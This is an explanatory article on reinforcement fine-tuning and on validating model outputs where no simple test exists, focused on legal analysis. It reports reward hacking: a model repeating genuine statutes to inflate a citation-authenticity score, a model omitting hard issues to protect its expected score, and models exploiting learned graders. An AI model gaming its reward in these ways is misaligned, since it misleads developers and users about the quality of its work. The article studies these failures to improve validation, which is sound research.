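# Validating the outputs of reinforcement fine-tuned language models where no simple test exists

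## Reinforcement fine-tuning and the problem of tasks without a simple test

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) further trains a language model after its general training. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader gives each one a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a program, a comparison with a reference answer, or a second language model. Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, trains a model to copy fixed examples of good answers, whereas RFT needs only a way to tell better answers from worse ones.

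Outputs are easy to grade in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the final number with the known solution or run the code against a set of tests. Much professional work is harder to grade. Two competent lawyers can read the same memo and disagree about whether it is right, and when a car brakes, nobody sees what would have happened had it swerved. A developer can still build a grader for such tasks and train a model against it, but the scores can rise without the outputs improving. Validation means gathering evidence, during training, before release or in use, that the outputs are correct enough for their purpose.

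### The training loop

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers adapting its models to their own tasks, describes a loop of sampling, grading and updating.

Sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt because a language model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) partly at random. The Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its better-known reasoning model. The grader then scores every answer in the group.

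The update needs a rule for turning scores into changes to the model. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a widely used one, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives each answer an "advantage", which measures how far the answer stands above or below the others written for the same prompt:

advantage = (score − group mean) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Four answers with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.21, so their advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (The exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four gives ±1.22.) Training then makes the tokens of the first answer more likely and those of the last less likely, while the two middle answers produce no push either way. To keep the model from changing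 too abruptly, training caps the incentive to move an answer's probability far in a single update and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

Because training only compares answers within a group, a grader that marks every answer 0.2 too low does no harm, but one that puts two answers in the wrong order pushes the model the wrong way. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small gaps, so scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 produce the same +1.41 and −1.41 as the example above. If those hundredths are noise in the grader, training treats the noise as a real difference in quality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias, in which the division gives extra weight to questions that the model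 gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

The basic version of GRPO also can't credit parts of an answer separately, because every token receives the same advantage. If a legal memo has nine sound paragraphs and one invented case, the whole memo gets a single score, and training pushes the probability of the sound paragraphs and the invented case in the same direction.

### Kinds of grader, and what a score stands for

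OpenAI's *Graders* describes the common types of grader. A string check returns 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. A text-similarity grader measures how much wording the answer shares with the reference. Developers can also write custom code, or prompt another language model, called a model judge, to mark the answer. They can combine these graders too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a question about a company's security policy, half the score comes from an exact match on "yes", "no" or "needs review", and the other half from a model judge's mark for the explanation.

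Simple graders can misjudge even a one-phrase answer. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) works through a medical task in which the model reads a case description and names the most likely outcome. If the model replies "gouty arthritis" where the reference has "gout", it fails a string match, though a human marker might give partial credit. The example therefore combines text similarity (85% of the score) with exact match (15%), but this grader also makes mistakes. It gave "gallstone ileus" only 0.82 against the reference "gall stone ileus", which is the same diagnosis. It gave "hypopituitarism" 0.48 against "pituitary adenoma", mostly for shared letters, although the first is a hormone deficiency and the second is a tumour. A model grader that compares meaning can avoid both mistakes, but it introduces errors of its own.

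All of these scores are proxy rewards, which are numbers that training increases as a substitute for the quality the developer wants. Similarity to a reference answer and a judge's mark are both proxies, so an answer can score well on either and still be wrong.

Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not, or even falls. The model need not intend this, because training reinforces any feature that happens to raise the judge's score, including a confident tone or a habit of phrasing.

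*DeepSeek-R1* used only rule-based scores for mathematics, code and logic, because DeepSeek's team had seen models exploit learned graders in large-scale training. No rule existed for general helpfulness, so the team used learned graders there, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure risked reward hacking. Keeping the exposure short limits the damage but does not show whether the answers are good, and a developer working in law cannot rely on rules as DeepSeek did for mathematics.

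### Why legal analysis has no simple test

Expert marking is an obvious difficulty because experts disagree. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, had three legal experts mark the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their marks correlated at 0.70 and differed by 1.95 points on average. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.49. *LEXam* presents this as substantial agreement. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026), an account of building a legal model at the information company Thomson Reuters, cites the same figures as evidence of a problem, arguing that training on such marks as they stand teaches the model "an averaged version of several incompatible standards".

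Whether the correlation of 0.70 or the kappa of 0.49 is the better guide depends on how the scores are used. Unlike correlation, kappa drops when one marker is harsher than another, so differences in harshness may explain some of the gap. GRPO cancels those differences as long as the same marker scores the whole group. But the 50 answers were drawn at random across questions, and they probably varied more in quality than several attempts by one model at one question would. If those attempts are within a point or two of each other, the choice of marker could easily determine which one training reinforces.

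Experts can disagree even when the question is narrow. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) asked three legal experts whether a passage from a French court decision applied a given article of the Civil Code without naming it. Few legal questions are narrower, since this one concerns only reasoning the court has already used. The experts still disagreed on a third of the 1,015 cases. Two-thirds of the false positives from the best combination of models were among those disputed cases, so the correct answer is itself in doubt for many of the apparent errors.

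Omissions are also hard to detect. Kardos-Nyheim describes research questions on which a good answer needs fifteen components, but an answer with only nine of them can look plausible. Every sentence in the weaker answer may be true, so a grader that checks only what the answer includes will pass it. A reader who does not know the missing six components may pass it too.

The result of a case doesn't establish whether the legal work was good, either. A lawyer can do good work and lose because a witness testifies badly or the judge decides an open legal question the other way, and a weak brief can win against a weaker one. Most legal advice never reaches a court.

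### Why real-time decisions have none

In driving, the outcome can be observed directly, since the car either crashes or doesn't, but only for the action the car takes. GRPO needs 16 or 64 answers to the same prompt, each with its own score. A car approaching a cyclist can brake, steer or carry on, and once it has braked, the other two actions can't be tried in that exact situation. Their scores have to come from another source, such as a simulator or a comparison with what a human driver did, and each of these is an imperfect proxy.

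The one result that does arrive is a noisy measure of the decision behind it, because reckless overtaking usually ends well and careful drivers sometimes get hit. The result may also come late. A lane choice that looks harmless can leave the car boxed in half a minute later, after it and the drivers around it have made many other decisions.

### OpenAI's conditions for the method

OpenAI lists conditions under which RFT works, and most of them follow from how the training loop uses scores. One is that the model must already succeed some of the time. If every sampled answer gets the minimum score, or every one the maximum, there is no better answer to reinforce. *DeepSeekMath* offers some support for this condition. It reports that reinforcement learning improved the answer its model gave most often, but not the chance that at least one of several tries was right. At least in that small model,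 training seems to have increased how often the model gave correct answers it could already produce.

The answer should also be hard to guess. On a yes-or-no question, a lucky guess earns the same score as a reasoned answer, so training reinforces any bad reasoning that came before it. The grader also has to score answers without human help.

The most important condition here is that qualified experts, working independently with only the instructions and information the model gets, should reach the same answer. Where they do not, OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends rewriting the prompt, adding context, or splitting the task into clearer parts until they agree. If no available grader can judge the answer, RFT "is not the right tool".

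This advice is sensible, and it explains why the legal uses that OpenAI lists are modest, such as finding relevant passages in case law or extracting excerpts that support a claim. But splitting a task changes what the training covers. "Should the client settle?" might become "Which clauses limit liability?" and "Which decisions interpret them?". Experts may well agree on the answers to those questions, and a grader can score them. The training and its validation then leave out the judgment that joins the answers together, which is what the client is paying for. The French experiment also suggests that some disagreement remains even when the pieces are very small.

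Kardos-Nyheim treats the remaining disagreement between annotators differently. When agreement dropped, the Thomson Reuters team took this as a sign that the task description was at fault, and tightened it. If disagreement persisted, the team considered the question contested and thought the model should learn that it was. This seems closer to how lawyers work, but it also makes grading harder, because the grader has to recognise an answer that correctly reports a dispute.

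### From a hosted service to open-weight models

Law has featured in public accounts of reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) from the start. On 25 November 2024, Thomson Reuters (2024) announced a proof-of-concept test of CoCounsel, its AI assistant for professionals, with a custom model built on OpenAI's o1-mini. OpenAI previewed RFT on 6 December, and its livestream featured CoCounsel as an example, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's new AI Reinforcement Fine-Tuning could transform how scientists use its models*. In its summary of the launch, OpenAI listed law among the suitable industries but described the method as most useful on tasks "that can be easily graded against the 'correct' answer". OpenAI later opened the service to verified organisations on one model, o4-mini, McKay reported on the news site Maginative.

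OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning platform, according to its *Deprecations* page. It closed the platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. RFT was due to end sooner, because OpenAI scheduled o4-mini for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

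Thomson Reuters had by then moved to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. On 24 August 2026 it launched its own language model, Thomson, which was first used for document review inside CoCounsel Legal (Thomson Reuters, 2026). *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger version starts from the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and that its training includes reinforcement learning on long research tasks. The paper puts the computing costs of the final training run at under $450,000 and the cost of the whole programme at about $40 million, most of it for reusable research and infrastructure. Other legal AI companies also have their own models, including Harvey with Tenet. A company that trains this way chooses its own graders and runs its own tests, without a platform's set options or rules to rely on.

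### Three jobs for validation

That company needs validation for three different jobs, and a method that does one of them well can be useless for another.

One job of a test is to supply the score for training. Scoring has to be automatic and use few resources because training needs so many scores. The figures in *DeepSeek-R1* imply more than five million graded answers for its first model, R1-Zero. The score also has to rank answers to the same prompt correctly, and keep doing so as training searches for any way to raise it.

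Another is the test before release, which measures how well the finished model does on tasks it has not trained on. This test needs hundreds of judgments instead of millions, so a developer can afford to pay experts for them. It has to be independent of the training grader, which is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's platform reported a validation reward on held-out prompts but computed it with the customer's own training grader, so a model that had learned to exploit that grader would score well there too. OpenAI warned customers about this and told them to inspect the model's behaviour before deploying it. According to OpenAI, a hacked grader shows up as high scores from the model judge and low scores from human experts. The platform also ran automatic safety checks in 13 categories, such as harassment and self-harm, but none of them tested whether the answers were correct.

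The last job is to check each output in use. A lawyer about to file a brief wants to know whether that brief is right, which a good average score on last month's test set can't show. There is no reference answer to compare it with, because nobody would have asked the model if one existed. In a moving car, the check has to finish in the fraction of a second before the decision takes effect, so a person has no time to review it.

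## Checking against reference answers and court decisions

The simplest substitute for a test is an answer that somebody competent has already given, such as an examiner's model solution or a court's decision. The grader then only has to tell whether the new answer agrees with it, which is much easier than marking the answer without a reference. For example, a grader doesn't need to know the law of limitation to see that "the claim is time-barred" and "the deadline for suing has passed" mean the same thing.

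### Matching free-form answers to a reference

A string match would reject that pair, so the grader is usually a model judge. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) used one to extend RFT beyond mathematics to exam questions in at least 48 subjects, with law among the most common. They started with 638,000 college-level multiple-choice questions, deleted the wrong options and kept the correct one as the reference, so the model has to write its own answer. By their count, a rule could check the answers to only 45.4% of such questions.

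The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the last line of the model's solution. It replies yes or no, and must reply no if the solution is unclear. A yes scores 1 and a no scores 0. A graded version uses the judge's probabilities instead, so borderline answers get intermediate scores. A yes with probability 0.9 scores 0.9, and a no with probability 0.7 scores 0.3.

Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 of the questions, using three training algorithms. Before training, the model got 15.0% of the test questions right, and supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers raised this to 23.1%. RFT with a rule that looked for the reference string in the answer reached 24.2% to 26.3%, and RFT with a model judge reached 26.6% to 31.2%. Training on a graded score gave better results than training on a yes or no under two of the algorithms and slightly worse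 results under the third.

As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy fell from 26.2% to 16.9% under the string rule but rose from 30.8% to 35.0% under the judge. The fall could be due to reward hacking, since an answer can contain the right words without being correct, but Su and colleagues do not establish the cause.

The marking was not independent of the training, though. The model that marked the test answers had also graded answers during training, or had produced the verdicts on which the team trained a smaller grader. Its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o's, but this is only some reassurance because GPT-4o is also a language model. The judge is also given only the last line of each answer, so even a hopeless argument gets full marks if its conclusion is right.

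Even deciding what counts as a match takes judgment. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, point out that whether 1 + 3.14 matches 1 + π depends on the question and the marking scheme. Similarly, "about two months' rent" may be precise enough in a letter to a client but not in a court order. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared rules with model judges and found that a strong judge became highly important when the data was harder to verify. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) does without a judge and has the model itself measure how consistent its answer is with the reference, which gives a graded score. This avoids running a separate judge, but the score then depends on the model being trained.

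### The court's decision as the reference

On a contested legal question, a reference answer from one expert is only that expert's view. A court's decision at least has authority, and courts issue decisions in large numbers. *LegalReasoner* (2025) built a dataset from 58,130 Hong Kong cases, and *JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 270,000 recent Chinese criminal judgments. The usual task is legal judgment prediction, in which the model reads the facts of a case and predicts the court's decision.

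Kang and colleagues reward the model for naming the right statutory articles, the right charge and a sentence close to the real one. The sentence score is

exp(−3 × |predicted − actual| / actual)

so a prediction of 10 months against an actual 12 scores about 0.61, and a prediction of 6 months scores about 0.22. *LegalEvolver* (2026) uses the same three targets and adds a score for the model's search queries.

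Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, use more of a judgment than its result. Their dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts. They kept only cases in which the law fixes the final order, using keywords such as "compensation for damages" and "negligence rate" to drop cases where the judge probably had discretion. This filtering makes the order a fairer standard, but it also removes damages claims, which are a large part of civil practice.

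A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracts the facts from each judgment and writes them as a case description. It then arranges the dispute as a tree. The root holds the plaintiff's claim and the court's final order, and each node below it holds one party's argument and the court's conclusion on it. A second pass corrects mistakes in the first.

In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued the insurer over a man's death. The policy covered the death only if it resulted from a sudden, fortuitous and external accident, and whether the accident was external depended on whether the man choked or fainted from an existing medical condition. The court dismissed the claim. An answer that predicts "dismissed" without mentioning any of these conditions for coverage is correct but nearly useless to a lawyer.

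LEGIT therefore gives an answer up to ten points:

- 5 for the right final order
- 2, divided equally among the issues, for mentioning them
- 3, divided the same way, for reaching the court's conclusion on them

Suppose a case has seven issues below the root. An answer that mentions four of them, agrees with the court on three and predicts the order correctly scores 5 + 8/7 + 9/7, or about 7.4.

To test whether people could apply these lists consistently, Lee and colleagues had seven licensed Korean lawyers mark language models' answers to 44 problems containing 300 issues. For each issue, the lawyers recorded whether the answer mentioned it and whether it reached the court's conclusion. They worked in two groups that could not confer, and the groups' scores agreed closely (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The lawyers did not rate the answers' overall quality, so the agreement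 shows that the lists are clear, but not that a higher score means better legal work.

The 44 problems also came from the test set, whose errors Lee and colleagues had fixed by hand. They left the training set uncorrected, as the language model had produced it. They inspected 50 training cases and found that one was unanswerable from the facts given and three were only partly answerable.

### What happens when only the result counts

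Lee and colleagues then used GRPO to train a small open-weight model, Gemma 3 4B, with two different rewards. One run used the full ten-point score, and the other gave ten points for the right final order and nothing for anything else. A larger Gemma model graded the training answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the test answers, so the test scores did not come from the training grader.

The untrained model averaged 4.02 points on the test. Training on the full score raised this to 4.77, and training on the final order alone raised it to 4.31. Some of the gap between the two trained models is expected, because half of the points are for issues and only the first was trained on them. Surprisingly, the model rewarded only for predicting the final order predicted it less well than the model whose reward also counted the issues.

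Lee and colleagues conclude that better reasoning leads to better outcomes. Another explanation is that when all eight answers in a group got the order wrong, the all-or-nothing reward scored them equally and GRPO had nothing to learn from, whereas points for issues could still separate them. Both explanations may be true, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. The size of the effect is also unknown, because they ran each training only once.

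Training on the full score also had a drawback, because the model mentioned fewer issues than before. LEGIT never deducts points for raising an issue, but raising one can still lower the expected score. In a case with seven issues, mentioning one and getting it wrong adds only 0.29 points, while a correct final order adds 5. If a mistake on a difficult issue lowers the chance of a correct order by more than about six percentage points, the model can expect a higher score by leaving the issue out. Lee and colleagues found that wrong conclusions on lower issues did more damage higher up the tree than missing ones did. For a lawyer, however, a missing issue is worse than a wrong paragraph, which the lawyer can at least check.

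Kang and colleagues also found that rewarding only the result raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average sentence score from 0.391 to 0.454, while their full method raised it to 0.536. The full method adds rewards for completing every step of the reasoning and for consistency between steps, such as a charge that fits the cited articles. It also gives more weight to some parts of the answer than to others.

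### Rewards for reasoning in Unilaw-R1 and LegalΔ

Two other projects tried to reward legal reasoning without a list of issues from a court. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions from Chinese legal exams. Their reward is

0.9 × correct option + 0.1 × correct format + 0.1 × legal validity

where a small model judge scores legal validity from 0 to 2, checking among other things whether the reasoning covers every option and cites statutes properly. With these weights, a correct option with worthless reasoning can earn 1.0 out of a possible 1.2, while a wrong option with faultless reasoning earns at most 0.3.

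Average accuracy on three legal benchmarks rose from 46.6% to 48.0% after supervised fine-tuning and to 50.4% after reinforcement learning. The headline figure of 53.2% also includes a procedure that revises answers when the model is in use. The legal validity reward sped up training and raised accuracy, measured by whether the model picked the correct option. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the step-by-step reasoning, so the gain is evidence of little beyond better exam results.

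Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalΔ*, multiply the score for a correct answer by a measure of how much the reasoning helped:

reward = correctness × σ(0.2 × ΔQ)

ΔQ is the rise in the model's raw confidence score for its answer when the reasoning comes first, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. The factor is 0.5 if the reasoning changes nothing and about 0.73 if it raises the score by 5. A small separate reward covers format. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the confidence term raised the average over five legal tasks from 70.48 to 73.45, with most of the gain coming from predicting court sentences.

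The formula penalises reasoning that has no bearing on the answer. But the model's confidence is a poor measure of legal soundness, because an invented precedent that supports the answer can raise it just as a real one can. Dai and colleagues found that the reasoning also raised the probability a second model assigned to the correct answer, but they report no check by lawyers.

### Are outcomes a fair measure of legal work?

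A strong brief can lose because of the facts of the case, but this matters less in training than it might seem. In judgment prediction, the model usually receives the facts as the court found them, so they already reflect the effect of a weak witness. The attempts that GRPO compares with each other also all start from the same facts.

The description that the model reads comes from a judgment, whose author already knew the result and chose which facts to mention. A high score therefore shows that a model can apply the law to facts that a judge has already sorted. A client needs a good deal more than that, because a lawyer has to give advice before anyone has established the facts.

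A correct prediction may rest on bad reasoning, which is more worrying. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students compared its reasoning with the court's and rated how fully it covered each step. The ratings averaged 4.27 out of 5 for correct predictions and 4.20 for wrong ones, and their correlation with correctness was just 0.08. The model predicted 77% to 82% of the results correctly, depending on the prompt, but always answering "violation" would have scored 77%.

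This study covered only 22 cases, with four or five wrong predictions per prompt and most ratings near the top of the scale, so it could easily have missed a modest link. Lee and colleagues found a strong link, with answers that did better on the issues also predicting the order more often. Part of that link is built into the scoring, because LEGIT counts an issue as correct only if the answer agrees with the court, and the court's conclusions on the issues lead to its order. The students, however, rated thoroughness, and a thorough answer can still disagree with the court.

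Given the 77% figure, rewarding only the result would favour a model that always answers "violation". Once every sampled answer is "violation", training can no longer correct the model.

A wrong prediction can also come from reasonable analysis. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, about printouts sent to a prisoner, the court accepted that the restriction was lawful because neither side disputed it. GPT-5.4, working without the parties' submissions, leaned towards finding the restriction unlawful, which may have been reasonable given the information it had. A judge's stated reasons also do not always explain the decision. *Judge AI* (2026) notes that an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn found three instances where a judge's decision did not fit the stated reasoning.

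Outcomes are still worth using because they come from real disputes and the developer did not write them. A developer who writes the marking criteria can unintentionally favour what the model already does well, but has no such influence over a court's order. In LEGIT, only the order is independent in this sense, since a language model extracted the issues. Judgments are also plentiful, so occasional surprising results should matter little as long as they don't all lean the same way.

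Rewarding outcomes can improve the reasoning too. In a comparison by Kang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 rated the model's legal reasoning at 3.14 out of 5 before reinforcement learning. Training on the outcome alone raised this to 3.36, and the full method raised it to 3.90. It therefore makes sense to keep the court's decision in the reward and also score the reasoning.

Kang and colleagues also tested the reasoning more directly. Their legal collaborators changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs, and checked whether the model's answer moved in the direction the law requires. It did so in 83% of cases after the full training, up from 61% after supervised fine-tuning. The team did not run this test on a model trained only on outcomes, so the results can't show how much the rewards for reasoning contributed. But the test can detect when a model has only learned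 which result is common, and it does not need a second court decision.

Changing the facts of a case also helps because the model may have read the published judgment, which makes it a weaker test before release. Raina and colleagues found in early experiments that models had memorised cases, especially famous ones. They switched to judgments published from April 2025, but GPT-5.4's training data ran to the end of August 2025, so roughly half of their cases could still have been in it.

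## Checking the parts of a legal answer that can be looked up or computed

Many legal questions have no court decision to check the answer against, but nearly every legal answer cites statutes or cases, and some contain a calculation. A grader can look up a citation or redo a calculation without knowing the right answer to the whole question, so these checks can work during training, before release and after release.

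### From the citation to the conclusion

Suppose a memo tells a landlord to return a deposit within 30 days and supports this with a sentence quoted from page 112 of a reported case. The memo could be wrong in several places, and a program is more useful for checking some of them than others.

| Question | What a program can do | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up its name and reference | Very little, if the database is complete |
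| Is the quotation exact? | Search the source for the words | Whether the missing context changes the meaning |
| Is the source still good law? | Look up repeals and recorded overrulings | Whether a later case weakens it without overruling it |
| Does it support the proposition? | Find the cited page | Nearly everything else |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Recompute a date or a sum, or check formal rules | Applying words like "reasonable", weighing conflicting authorities |

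*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should judge whether the cited authority supports each claim, including whether the authority applies in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date. Court records support this. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving false AI output. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support.

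It is easiest to check that a cited source exists when only a fixed list of sources is permitted. *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract the issues and legal references from about 330,000 Italian tax judgments. A separate program finds the references in both the judgment and the model's output, converts them to standard identifiers, and deletes from the output any that the judgment does not contain.

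A memo can cite any reported case, so checking its citations requires a much larger database. Gaps in that database cause false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found that 132 genuine citations in their test set were missing from CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false. GPT-5, which more often searched elsewhere before deciding, flagged 25.0%. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a case is still good law. Commercial databases do, but people without a lawyer often have no access to them.

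Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appellate briefs and had models look for them with search tools. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations, 83.2% of the misstated holdings (the legal points that the cases decided) and only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Free databases often leave page numbers out. The figure for quotations could be close to 100%, because a plain text search will find an altered word once the model has the right opinion. False alarms were a bigger problem, since only 40.8% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. For Claude Opus 4.8, running in the coding tool Claude Code, 76.1% of flags were correct, but the model found only 62.8% of the errors.

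It is harder to detect that a source doesn't support a proposition when the source is on the right topic. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations a paragraph and the text of the authority it cited, and asked whether the text supported the paragraph. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When only the page number was wrong, so that the text came from elsewhere in the same case, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it discussed the same subject.

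A model with a higher catch rate was not always a better checker, because it could also flag more valid citations. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages but also flagged 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4% of the valid citations but missed nearly two-thirds of the wrong pages. The true catch rates could be somewhat higher, because some pages labeled wrong may have supported the point. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels on only 84% to 88% of a small sample.

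Models also tend to choose an authority when none of the options is right. Demir gave models a passage from a court opinion and a list of possible holdings for the case it cited, with "none of these" as an option. When the correct holding was missing, six generative models still picked a listed holding in 38% to 86% of cases. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But it also answered "none of these" in 26% of the cases where the correct holding was on the list.

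### Rewarding genuine statutes

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the checks on whether a cited article exists and is quoted accurately as a training reward for Chinese law. The grader extracts the statute name, article number and quoted text of each citation in the model's reasoning, then searches a database for the real article closest in meaning to that text. The citation counts as genuine if the name and number match that article and the quoted text appears in it word for word. For example, an answer that quotes the theft provision of China's Criminal Law, Article 264, but labels it Article 266 fails because the number doesn't match.

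The reward is the share of citations that are genuine:

authenticity score = genuine citations / all citations

An answer with no citations scores 0, so the model can't avoid the check by citing nothing.

To test the effect of training on the authenticity score, Hu and colleagues took a supervised fine-tuned model and trained it with ordinary GRPO on that score together with their main rewards for the legal task. The authenticity score rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the score for applying the right statutes, which they wanted to improve, rose only from 0.667 to 0.669. Citations per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46. The model had learned to repeat genuine statutes, mentioning each correct and relevant one 4.87 times on average, up from 1.21.

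Repeating genuine citations raises the score because it lowers the proportion that are false. An answer with four citations, two of them false, scores 2/4 = 0.50. If the model repeats the genuine ones until there are twelve citations in all, the answer still has two false citations but scores 10/12 = 0.83.

The averages suggest that most of the rise comes from dilution rather than better citing. Before this training, the average answer had about 1.5 false citations out of 3.18. Adding true citations to reach a total of 12.46, without removing any false ones, would raise the score to about 0.88. This estimate is rough because the reported score is an average of ratios.

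Repeating a statute to earn more reward is reward hacking, even though the grader may have judged every citation correctly. Counting each statute only once would stop the repetition, but the model could still pad its answers with real statutes that are irrelevant. Hu and colleagues use a separate reward for whether the cited statutes support the conclusion, but it relies on a model judge, which can make mistakes that a lookup would not.

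Their own remedy limits how long training uses each supporting reward. The main rewards stay on throughout, while supporting rewards, such as the one for authenticity, are used one at a time. The system tests the model on held-out questions at regular intervals. If the best result has barely improved over four rounds of testing, the system stops using the current supporting reward, restores the best version of the model from that period and moves on to the next supporting reward.

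With this schedule, the authenticity score reached only 0.761, but the legal task score rose to 0.681 and citations per answer stayed at 4.27. The gain over ordinary GRPO on the legal task is small, and Hu and colleagues report one result per method, so some of it may be due to chance. The reduction in padding is much clearer. In a broader comparison, training on all six supporting rewards at once scored slightly lower than using the main rewards alone (0.7671 against 0.7684), while training with the schedule scored 0.7786.

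The schedule depends on a reliable score for the held-out questions. Hu and colleagues could get one because their questions came from real cases with known answers. Without such answers, a developer would struggle to tell when a reward had stopped helping.

### Turning law into a program

A stricter grader could check the reasoning itself. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose translating law into formal logic and checking it much as a proof checker tests a mathematical proof. A language model would translate the law using an extended version of Catala, a programming language designed for statutes. Catala represents a provision as a general rule with exceptions. If one exception applies, it decides the result, and if two apply, the program reports a conflict.

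A small checker, separate from the language model, then verifies that the program's parts fit together and that certain conditions hold for every possible input. For example, it shows that the tax owed is never negative by searching for an input that would make it negative and proving that none exists.

Once someone has written the rules for legal deadlines as a program, the checker can guarantee that a date follows from them. Under German law, for example, a one-month period triggered by an event on 31 January 2027 ends on 28 February, because February has no 31st. That day is a Sunday, so the deadline moves to Monday, 1 March. Such a guarantee would be valuable, because Heydari and Leowald cite figures from an Oregon insurer that attribute 28% of malpractice claims to missed deadlines.

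The guarantee is weaker for open standards. To decide whether Congress may regulate an activity as interstate commerce, American courts use a list of factors, including whether the activity is economic. The checker can confirm that an analysis covers every factor in the right order. But the language model still classifies growing a plant at home as "economic" or not, and the checker uses that classification without verifying it.

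The guarantee also does not cover the translation of the statute into code. If the program contains the wrong rule, the checker will confirm the wrong result. Heydari and Leowald call this the specification gap. They propose narrowing it by testing programs on worked examples from legal commentary and by having experts read the code beside the statute. The guarantee does not cover the facts either. The checker can calculate a deadline from the date a letter arrived, but it cannot establish that date.

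Heydari and Leowald would train the translating model with GRPO, giving full marks to a program that is well formed and passes the worked examples, partial credit to one that is well formed but fails them, and nothing otherwise. They call this a perfect reward signal, which seems too strong because the checker can't certify that the translation is correct, and translation is the skill they want to train. A program could earn full marks and still get the rule wrong for a situation that the worked examples leave out. The Chinese experiment had a similar problem, in that the repeated statutes were all genuine.

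They have not tested the system against other legal AI, but Catala itself has already helped reveal a bug in the software that calculates family benefits in France.

### Tax calculations that can be declined

Researchers have tested this idea most directly in tax law. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) used 100 invented cases and nine sections of the US tax code, which the dataset's creators had edited to remove ambiguity. Models either calculated the tax directly or wrote a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, for a solver to run. If the program failed or took more than ten seconds, the system declined the case.

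They also estimated what the errors would cost. An overpayment costs the amount overpaid. An underpayment costs a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, but only if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the true tax. Declining to answer costs $270, the average American's expense for filing a return.

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
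| o3 with solver | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| GPT-5 alone | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 with solver | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 with solver and hand-translated statutes | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |

The solver made errors smaller as well as rarer. Without it, o3's 44 wrong answers cost more than $14,000 each on average. With it, declined cases account for $27 of the $47.43, and the rest works out to about $136 per wrong answer. GPT-5 got fewer cases right with the solver than without it, but cost less because it declined a third of the cases.

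Declining more often does not always lower costs. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same answer by direct calculation and by solver, using the hand-translated statutes, it made no errors but declined 53 cases. Its average cost was $143.10 per case, all from declining. The cost measure is lenient because it assigns no cost to smaller underpayments and leaves out the time and stress of an audit.

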